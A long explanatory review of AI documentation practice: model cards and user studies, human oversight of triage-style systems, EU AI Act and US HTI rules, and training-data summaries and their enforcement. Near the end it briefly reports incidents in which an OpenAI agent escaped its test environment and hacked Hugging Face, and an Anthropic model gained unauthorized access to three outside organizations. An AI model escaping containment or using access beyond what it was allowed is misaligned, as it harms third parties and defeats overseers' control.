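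Eight of the 20 participants could not correctly describe what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier, two thought the general language model it was adapted from also did sentiment analysis, one mistook a dataset for the model, and one gave no answer. Another three answered correctly but were unsure. Some of the confusion arose because the information was split between two cards, one for the original model and one for the adapted version.

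The researchers then demonstrated an interactive card with a short summary, definitions and warnings. Users could type in their own sentences, disagree with the model's answer and check its accuracy for particular groups. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

These are opinions about a tool that its designers had just demonstrated. Everyone had also seen the standard card first, so some of the improvement probably came from seeing the same model a second time. Many of the features people liked, such as the definitions and the clearer layout, would work just as well on a standard card.

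One of these features is a warning when a group's results come from very few examples. In an earlier study with ten experts, Crisan and colleagues saw one participant conclude that a model worked well for a group, then notice the small sample and change their mind. A hospital could make the same mistake with the triage model's results for children who need an interpreter.

The interactive card did less for ethical reflection. It offered example sentences that mentioned sensitive characteristics, but only four analysts thought the ethics features could stimulate discussion. One analyst asked how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another had read "bias" as a technical term unrelated to discrimination. Two opposed more detailed guidance because it might give people a false sense of security. The study measured understanding mostly through what people said about the cards.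 It did not test whether anyone would reject an unsuitable model.

### Wikipedia editors choose a threshold

People may understand a model card better if they discuss it with others whom the model would affect. *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this with 15 editors of the English and Dutch Wikipedias. Wikipedia uses a model called ORES to estimate the likelihood that an edit has damaged an article. As with the triage model, a lower threshold catches more damaging edits but gives volunteers more to review.

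In four workshops, each editor moved the threshold, saw how the error rates changed for newcomers, experienced editors and anonymous editors, and made a model card for the setting they preferred. The group then compared the cards in a table, discussed them and wrote a joint proposal. If members disagreed, the group could propose up to three settings.

Fourteen editors completed surveys before and after. On average, they rated their understanding of ORES at 5.36 out of 10 before and 7.64 after, and the number who prioritized overall accuracy fell from nine to five. One Dutch editor switched to a different setting after hearing that administrators did not want the first one. An English editor who liked to see many flagged edits suggested showing fewer to new moderators, who might find the decisions overwhelming.

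The study had no comparison group, and the editors also received a briefing and talked for much of a session lasting two to three hours, so the cards may have contributed only a little to the change. Confidence is also an unreliable measure of understanding. Shen and colleagues describe minimizing false positives as catching all the damaging edits, but one editor used the phrase to mean having fewer edits to judge, which is nearly the opposite. Testing whether editors could predict the effect of a new threshold would have been more informative.

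Some of the same researchers had already tried a similar exercise in a computer science course. In *Value Cards*, Shen, Deng and colleagues (2021) gave students model cards for eight versions of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Some groups also got a checklist, descriptions of the people affected, or both. The researchers report that students came to understand the trade-offs between error rates better. Because every group had the model cards, the exercise cannot show how much the cards helped.

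### Concerns that developers left off the card

Mitchell and colleagues wanted the ethical considerations section of a model card to show readers what developers had thought about, even if they had found no solution. *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024) compared what developers thought about with what they wrote down. Eight developers, all with graduate training in computer science, each filled in a card for an imaginary system that would score either loan or university applicants. They thought aloud as they worked and answered questions afterwards.

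| Topic | Spoken passages | Written passages |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a development choice was ethical | 22 | 4 |
| Consequences they wanted to avoid | 14 | 2 |
| How much the system should decide on its own | 13 | 7 |
| People the system could affect | 9 | 0 |

People naturally say more than they write, and the spoken passages include the interview, which asked directly about people the system might affect. (The paper later mentions one written reference to these people.) Still, the omissions followed a pattern, since the developers sometimes wrote about choices they considered ethical but never recorded that a choice was unethical.

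One developer joked about being "a little unethical" by asking loan applicants for their address, and later wrote that the model might use addresses to turn people down. The card did not describe this as an ethical problem. Another developer decided using age was unfair and claimed to have removed it, but age was still on the card's list of variables. Readers of that card would assume the model used age and nobody had objected.

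When asked, all eight said they had left out nothing relevant. Nunes and colleagues suggest that developers may have thought the card was the wrong place for such concerns or been reluctant to write them down. Similarly, only three of the 16 participants in the DocML experiment added anything about ethics to their cards.

This study measured whether developers recorded concerns they had already noticed. It cannot show that the card made them notice, because every participant worked with one and read a summary of ethical principles beforehand. The participants also came from the researchers' own department, and most were already interested in the ethics of machine learning. Still, the results suggest that an empty ethics section doesn't mean developers had no concerns, and an auditor might learn more by asking them.

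Seven of the eight developers wanted a person to check the system's decisions, but that person would not have many of the warnings the developers had spoken aloud.

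## Documentation for people who supervise a system in use

A nurse who works with the triage model can accept a ranking, check it by looking at the patient again, override it with her own judgment, or stop using the model. She needs different facts for each decision. The examples below are invented.

| Decision | Facts she needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | What the model is for and what input it expects | Ranks arriving patients by urgency; needs a pulse reading |
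| Check | Where it makes more mistakes | Wrong for 17% of children and 2% of adults |
| Override | What kind of mistake it makes and what information it lacks | Tends to rank feverish infants too low; often has no pain score |
| Stop | When the vendor advises against using it, and whom to tell | Unreliable if the pulse monitors fail; name of the manager on duty |

An error rate alone would lead the nurse to check children's rankings more carefully, but she would not know whether to expect them to be too high or too low. The entry about infants lets her know which to expect. She also needs to see this information on the screen beside the ranking.

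Her manager looks at many cases together and can compare their error rate with the documented one. If the hospital found 50 wrong rankings among 200 children instead of the expected 34, the manager would have good reason to ask whether the patients or the model had changed. At the documented rate, a count that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Where to spend 200 checks

Suppose the model ranks 800 adults and 200 children in a week and makes the same 50 errors as in the model card example, 16 on adults and 34 on children. Staff have time to check 200 of the 1,000 rankings. If they choose at random, they can expect to examine about 10 errors (200 × 5%). If they know the model is less accurate on children and check all 200 of the children's rankings, they examine 34 errors.

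| Rankings checked | Errors among them | Errors nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 chosen at random | 10 | 40 |
| All 200 children | 34 | 16 |
| 150 children and 50 adults, chosen at random within each group | 26.5 | 23.5 |

The calculation assumes that the documented error rates still hold. Suppose the vendor updates the model, and the error rate falls to 2% for children but rises to 5% for adults. Staff who follow the old card would find four errors by checking all the children, but about nine by checking at random. They would also be unlikely to notice the change among adults. Keeping 50 checks for adults is somewhat less efficient, but if the adult error rate rose to 10%, staff would find about five errors in those checks instead of one.

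It also assumes that staff catch every error they check and leave correct rankings alone. The model ranks 166 of the 200 children correctly and 34 incorrectly. If nurses fix half of the wrong rankings but make one in ten of the correct ones wrong, they remove 17 errors and add about 17. Patients would then be no safer overall, even if nurses used the documentation to choose the right patients to check.

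### Telling people where an AI fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether people make better decisions when they know an AI's weak points. They recruited 225 online workers in the United States for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images and identifying birds. They randomly assigned each person to one task and one of three conditions: working alone, seeing the AI's answers, or seeing the answers along with "behavior descriptions", short statements of how the AI performs on a particular type of case.

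Everyone judged 30 items. The researchers simulated the AI so that each person would see the same number of mistakes.

| Items | AI's accuracy | Example from the hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from the whole dataset | 95% | Any review |
| 5 from one weak group | 40% | Reviews of under 50 words |
| 5 from another weak group | 20% | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |

The descriptions appeared beside the ten items from the weak groups. For example, participants would read that the AI confused two similar birds 80% of the time. They therefore did not have to search for the information or remember it.

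People with descriptions were more accurate than people working alone on two tasks, by about 14 percentage points for hotel reviews (95% interval 6 to 22) and 8 points for birds (0 to 16). There was no significant difference on satellite images, where people got about 90% right without help and the AI's overall accuracy was 73%.

Comparing people who had the descriptions with people who saw only the AI's answers is a better test of the descriptions themselves. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups on any task, but with about 23 people per group after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

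The descriptions clearly helped in one of the six weak groups, a pair of woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they followed its mistakes. People who also saw the descriptions did not have this problem. The difference among the three conditions (p = 0.002) remains significant after correction for testing six groups.

In the hotel task, participants could have gained much more from the descriptions. A review is either real or fake, so someone who knows that the AI is right only 20% of the time on a group of reviews can reverse its answers there and be right 80% of the time. Following the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversing it in both weak groups would give 26 correct answers out of 30 (87%), while always following it would give 22 (73%). People with descriptions averaged about 70%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect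 that participants did not know whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong. People looking at a woodpecker, by contrast, could compare the picture with the other species. Similarly, a nurse may make better use of a warning about children if she can retake the child's pulse.

Cabrera and colleagues also conclude that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for the other 20 items, where it was usually right. This would be useful, because a supervisor who knows where a system is weak can save time elsewhere. But the evidence is limited. On the ordinary hotel reviews, people with descriptions were about 7 points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers, and the difference was not significant.

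The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was or whether they would use it again. A study that measured only trust would have missed the improvement on the woodpeckers.

People who are given descriptions may also improve with practice. In the fitted trends, their accuracy rose by about 18 points over the 30 hotel reviews and 9 points over the 30 birds. Cabrera and colleagues present this unplanned analysis as exploratory.

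The participants were not experts, earned $2 each and faced no consequences for mistakes. The researchers told them that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the items they saw. The descriptions were accurate and covered exactly the groups in which the AI was weak. A vendor's documentation might miss a weak group, and the nurse would have no warning for those patients.

### Telling people about the training data

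The triage vendor could instead tell nurses that only 4% of the patients in the training data were children. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) showed participants this kind of information about the training data behind AI systems in four scenarios. The explanations affected how trustworthy participants thought a system was and helped them judge whether it was fair. Participants gave opinions about the systems but did not supervise them, so the study cannot show whether the explanations would have helped them catch more mistakes.

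People may also overlook a problem if they see the data without an explanation. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen and Sundar, 2025) reports three experiments with 769 people, using versions of an AI system that recognizes facial expressions. In one version, most of the happy faces in the training data were white and most of the sad ones were Black. Most participants noticed no bias. In the third experiment, which included equal numbers of Black and white people, Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice the bias, mainly when the sad faces were Black.

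If the documentation gave the size of each group, readers wouldn't have to spot the imbalance themselves. One of the engineers in Boyd's experiment also missed it. Even with the group sizes, a nurse would have to guess how the shortage of children affects the rankings, whereas she can act directly on an error rate of 17%.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot provide this oversight, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. The policies also help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

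Lack of time is part of the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. If a proper check of a triage ranking took three minutes, 200 checks would take ten hours. If a hospital allowed one hour for them, staff would have 18 seconds per patient.

More information does not always help. Cabrera and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians made more errors than usual after seeing incorrect AI predictions, and others in which explanations of an AI's answers made people rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. Another study found that people were worse at detecting errors when they saw more detail about how a model worked.

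People do sometimes overrule an algorithm on a large scale. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

These figures do not show how many of the clinicians' decisions were right, or whether documentation influenced them. The reviewers' task was also easier in one respect than the triage nurse's, because they knew which requests the AI had not approved, while the nurse has to find the mistakes among a thousand plausible rankings.

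Another reply is that oversight fails because of poor working conditions, which an organization can improve. A hospital can meet at least some of the four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by giving nurses authority and the right information. The woodpecker result offers some support for this view, but the other five weak groups show that knowing about a weakness is often not enough.

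Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Since this review takes place before adoption, someone would still have to notice if the algorithm became less accurate later.

A hospital could produce the kind of evidence Green wants with a small trial. It could give nurses 100 past visits with known outcomes, include some wrong rankings, and randomly assign half the nurses to see the warning about children. The hospital could then compare how many wrong rankings each group corrected and how many correct ones they made wrong, which would show whether the warning improves decisions. Recording these results in the hospital's own documentation would be more useful than stating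 that a nurse reviews every ranking.

### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The high-risk systems for which the EU's AI Act requires human oversight are those that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Emergency triage systems for patients are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III. Three articles connect the documentation to the person who supervises the system:

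| Article | Who must act | Main duties | What this could mean for triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Supply clear instructions for use | The vendor gives the error rate for children and tells hospitals to recheck their rankings |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | The screen shows the warning and lets a nurse change a ranking |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system | The hospital trains nurses and gives them authority to override |

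Under Article 13, the instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe the oversight measures that Article 14 requires. These measures must let people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer), interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

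Article 26 legally requires the hospital to use the system as instructed and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Poor instructions could therefore weaken oversight at every hospital that follows them.

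These duties address some of Green's concerns, particularly about supervisors who lack training or authority. But Article 14 does not specify a test of how many errors supervisors catch, and Article 26 sets no minimum time for each case. Article 13 requires performance results for specific groups only "when appropriate". A vendor might argue that separate results for children are unnecessary, but the nurse needs them to choose which rankings to check.

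None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review.

| Type of high-risk system | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

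The Slovenian regulator AKOS also describes the postponement in its guidance. The later date could apply to a triage model that counts as a medical device. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU time to publish standards for complying with the rules. Until then, nobody can measure whether the instructions improve oversight under the Act.

Providers and deployers already have a more general duty to support AI literacy among staff who work with these systems. A hospital could meet part of this duty by teaching nurses what its triage model's error rates mean. Providers of general-purpose models have separate documentation duties.

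### Model facts labels in hospitals

In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed a one-page label to give clinicians the most important facts about a model, and filled it in for a sepsis model at Duke University's hospitals. The label summarizes what the model does, how well it performed and how to use it, and warns against inappropriate uses. The paper does not report a trial of whether clinicians who see the label make better decisions.

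US regulators later required similar information on a much larger scale. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) announced HTI-1, a rule meant to let clinical users assess algorithms for qualities such as fairness, validity and safety. The rule introduced the 31 "source attributes" described earlier. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

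The rule had a wide potential reach. A 2021 survey cited by ASTP/ONC (2025), the federal health technology office, found that 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had certified record software. But the information was not necessarily available to everyone who cared for patients. According to Healthcare Dive, developers had to give access to "a limited set of identified users", so a nurse outside that group would have depended on someone else to pass on a warning.

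### Why the US requirement is ending

On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed removing the model card requirement. Most people who commented on the change opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. In a comment letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model cards to nutrition labels. ONC still dropped the requirement, but it scaled back other parts of the proposal. It had wanted to remove 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria but removed only 14, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

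The final rule, HTI-5, takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress. Pennic reports that the rule also ends requirements to manage the tools' risks and monitor "drift", a change in performance over time. A hospital could therefore lose both the original warning about children and later evidence that the problem had worsened.

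Nonalgorithmic gives the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and other federal rules already covered the safety of algorithms. Those rules include the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, but many decision-support tools in health records fall outside it.

Fung and colleagues' work on disclosure suggests why clinicians might ignore the cards. Clinicians in an emergency department are unlikely to see a separate page of 31 attributes when they make a decision. A short warning beside a child's ranking might work better, as the behavior descriptions did in the woodpecker example.

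Some commenters replied that the cards were meant for the hospital staff who buy AI tools, govern their use and oversee safety. A count of how often clinicians open a card excludes these readers. One committee could read the triage card once, decide not to use the model for children, and protect every child who arrives afterwards. Nonalgorithmic does not report how often either group read the cards, or whether hospitals with the cards caught more errors. Low use by clinicians is a reason to redesign the cards for them, but weak evidence that hospitals gained nothing.

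Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and requiring them again with every update. This would help large hospitals more than small ones, which may have less power to negotiate and fewer people to read the answers.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. Such a log could show the triage manager that nurses have only seconds for each check, or that they have started changing many more children's rankings. To calculate a new error rate, the hospital would also need to record patients' outcomes, because an override shows only that the nurse disagreed with the model.

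## Documentation for regulators, auditors and the public

Regulators and auditors work mainly from documents, which they can use in four ways, shown here with invented examples.

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Check a claim | The vendor advertises a 5% error rate, so the auditor asks for the individual test results and counts the errors |
| Choose what to test | Only 4% of the patients in the training data are children, so the regulator tests the model on children |
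| Compare providers | Two vendors define an error in the same way, and one reports 17% for children while the other reports 6% |
| Assign responsibility | A manager signed a report on the poor results for children, then sold the model to a children's hospital |

Choosing what to test matters because tests cost money. Suppose the regulator can afford 100 test cases, and one patient in five is a child. A random sample would include about 20 children. If the model ranked three of them wrongly, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on children would be about 5% to 36%. If the regulator tested 100 children instead and found 17 wrong rankings, the interval would be about 11% to 26%.

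### Three levels of access

EU law adds a third level of documentation between what a provider publishes and its internal records, such as training logs and staff messages. This is a fuller file than the public documents, meant for authorities and for companies that build products on someone else's model.

| Level | Who can read it | Legal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Training-data summaries under Article 53 of the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013; transparency reports under California's SB 53 |
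| File for authorities or downstream companies | Regulators; companies that build on a model | Technical documentation under Articles 11 and 53 |
| Internal records | The provider's staff; regulators with the power to demand them | Information requests under Article 91 |

A public summary may be enough to compare providers or to notice that something is missing. Checking the triage vendor's 5% figure would require the test results, which are in the file or the internal records.

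### The technical file for a high-risk system

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep the documentation up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose and design, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the human oversight measures, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" for the part on training data, which covers where the data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned them, and how people labeled them.

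The triage vendor would also have to state how accurate the model is for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. The hospital's instructions don't always have to include these results, so a regulator could find an error rate for children that the hospital never received.

The provider keeps this file for ten years and gives it to national authorities on request, but the public does not see it. The authorities can also demand the training and test data and, in some circumstances, the source code.

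The postponement of the high-risk duties also covers Article 11, so it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Some countries may need the time. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

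### What general-purpose model providers must hand over

General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build on them. Article 53 gives their providers four duties, which have applied to new models since August 2, 2025:

- Keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and for national authorities. It covers the design choices and their reasons, the training data, the computing power and energy used, and the test results.
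- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". They still have to publish the summary.

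The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a model documentation form that covers both sets of non-public information and marks who receives each item. For example, companies that build on the model learn what types of input it accepts, but only authorities learn how much energy was used to train it. If the triage vendor uses a general-purpose model to read nurses' notes and receives too little information about it, the vendor can now complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel.

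The European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its officials describe private "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as their first choice. If those fail, the AI Office can demand information, test the model, require the provider to reduce a risk, impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn. An EU regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows the AI Office to request the source code or access through a programming interface for a test.

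### GPT-6 Astra's summary and the template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a template with sections on the model, its data sources, and how the provider handled copyright and illegal material. The Commission wants the summary to help copyright holders, people whose personal data may be in the training set, researchers, and companies that need to judge how diverse the data are.

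A provider has to publish the summary of a model's training data by the time the model goes on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If further training changes the data, the provider has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the summary.

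OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated one day before the model's EU release. It is seven pages long and far more informative than the single sentence about training data in the model's system card, but it falls short of the template in places.

| What the template asks for | OpenAI's entry |
|---|---|
| Amount of text, in one of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) |
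| Names of large public datasets | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages |
| The main websites crawled | Types of site, such as "legal and government resources" |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Names of private datasets, if publicly known | None |
| Products that supplied user data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| General-purpose models that generated training data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, among others |

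The most serious gap is the missing list of websites. The Commission's notice is ambiguous here. Its main text calls for the top domain names in "summarised narrative form", but a footnote specifies a list of names such as "example.com", covering the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. The FAQ also says copyright holders will get a list. OpenAI could argue that a description of site types is a narrative summary, but the footnote makes that hard to defend.

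A publisher of medical leaflets cannot tell from OpenAI's entry whether OpenAI crawled its website. Even a complete list might not show this. If a provider had crawled a million domains, the list would include 100,000 of them, and the owners of the other 900,000 would have to ask the provider. The Commission recommends that providers answer such questions but does not require it.

The AI Office could follow up on the crawling dates. The earliest is before OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either someone else collected that material or the date is wrong. When asked whether it had licensing agreements with copyright holders, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No" and described "broad partnerships". An official could ask how many of these partnerships cover training data.

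Other omissions result from the template itself, which does not require a list of individual works or the share of data from each source. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of the data, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the template's ranges. Readers already learn little from the top range for text. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, notes that SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, is in the same range as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

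### Grades for 64 summaries

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin looks for these summaries and grades them. By December 2026 it had found 80 and graded 64, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The "transparency" grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The "usefulness" grade reflects how easily people can find and understand the information. Counting the grades on the lab's list gives these totals:

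| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic received D+ for usefulness. The top usefulness grades went to smaller developers, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes the open model Apertus.

The method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), by three of the people behind the tracker. It measures how well a provider filled in the form, and a false entry could score well if nothing contradicted it. A provider can also get a high usefulness grade by writing very little. In AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026), the part on private data scores 100 out of 100 for usefulness but 35 for transparency, because it is easy to understand and omits recommended details.

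The lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none that it could find, including Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It calls this analysis preliminary. There is no official register, so the lab may have missed some summaries.

The number of summaries rose sharply around the start of enforcement. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed five summaries and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although the duty had applied for seven months. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but version 1 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, 2026, three days before the Commission could impose fines. This timing suggests that the threat of fines mattered. The threat cannot explain the whole increase, because companies also released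 new models and the researchers kept searching.

### California's two laws

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve subjects, including how the developer obtained and cleaned the data and whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or AI-generated material. The law does not require developers to give regulators more detailed documentation, and it sets no penalty of its own.

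OpenAI's summary under AB 2013 names broad categories such as public web pages, licensed datasets and user data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) points out that a copyright holder cannot learn from the summary whether a particular work is included. xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that it takes the company's trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March, and the company is appealing.

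SB 53, also in force since January 1, 2026, addresses dangerous capabilities and applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that lists the model's intended uses, restrictions on use, languages, and output types. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

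SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions where possible and keep the full version for five years. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days.

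### Why a list of contents may not be enough

Orr argues that laws on training data require the wrong information. A list of a dataset's contents does not explain why somebody included them, and those reasons determine whose data a company uses and whose interests it protects. People build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, each of which affects the next. Documentation written afterwards makes this process look orderly, so outsiders cannot see where the developers could have chosen differently.

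His example is web crawlers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not disclose how their crawlers find new pages or which ones they collect first, even though research shows that these choices can favor older, well-connected English-language sites. A longer list of websites would not reveal the rule used to choose them. Similarly, the triage vendor could truthfully state that it dropped every visit with no pulse reading, but a regulator would not know whether it did so because the monitors were faulty or because the model scored better without those visits.

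Still, contents alone can be enough for some purposes. A publisher who wants to know whether OpenAI crawled its website needs only to see its domain name listed. Bandy and Vincent found the duplicates and copyright notices in BookCorpus without knowing why its creators had chosen those books.

The EU also requires providers to record some of the reasons, but in the confidential files. Both Annex IV and the documentation for the AI Office must include the main design choices and the reasons for them. So for the EU, part of the disagreement is about who should be able to read the reasons. Orr's point about tidy stories also applies to these files, since an official who receives a polished explanation might need the original messages and logs to check it.

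The main argument for keeping the public version short is that it protects trade secrets, since a competitor could use a detailed list to copy an expensive mixture of data. The European Commission therefore asks for more detail about public datasets than about licensed ones, whose owners already know about the deal.

Providers also fear lawsuits. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the summaries could expose companies to copyright claims in the United States and discourage some from releasing models in the EU. Orr agrees that copyright cases have encouraged secrecy. This legal risk is a burden on companies, but it is also a reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure, because the companies with the most to hide would disclose the least.

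Filling in the form seems manageable. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that small teams of researchers and open-source developers have produced good summaries. But these teams often rely on public datasets that are easy to name, so their experience may understate the work for a company with thousands of private sources.

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers led by Stanford University score companies on 100 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the index added new indicators and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data remained one of the most opaque areas. The scores predate AB 2013 and the start of EU enforcement, so they cannot show whether either has helped.

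### Whether disclosure has led to action

The clearest enforcement step so far was a response to missing documents. On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission had contacted developers who had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

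A standard public form makes this kind of enforcement easy, because anyone can see when a company has not published it. In March, researchers had pointed out missing summaries, though Virkkunen did not say whether their work influenced the choice of companies. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

The AI Office also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Events seem to have mattered more than documents in prompting these requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews linked the requests to two incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.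 The AI Office reportedly found the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient and demanded more. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

One provider may also have corrected its summary. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* graded the summary for that model C for transparency and C+ for usefulness, with almost no points for the part on crawled data. The lab's December list gives the same model B+ and A+ but does not explain the change. The Swiss developers may have filled the gaps after reading the evaluation, since the lab invites providers to send it updated summaries, but the lab could also have changed its scoring.

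These examples concern the quality of documents and the questions that regulators ask, and none involves a fine, a model that a regulator kept off the market, or a buyer who refused a model because of its training-data summary. Enforcement is only four months old and much of it is private, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence that the summaries have no effect. The AI Office could make the summaries' effect easier to judge by publishing how many companies revised a summary after a request, what they changed, and whether a copyright holder or another company used the new information.
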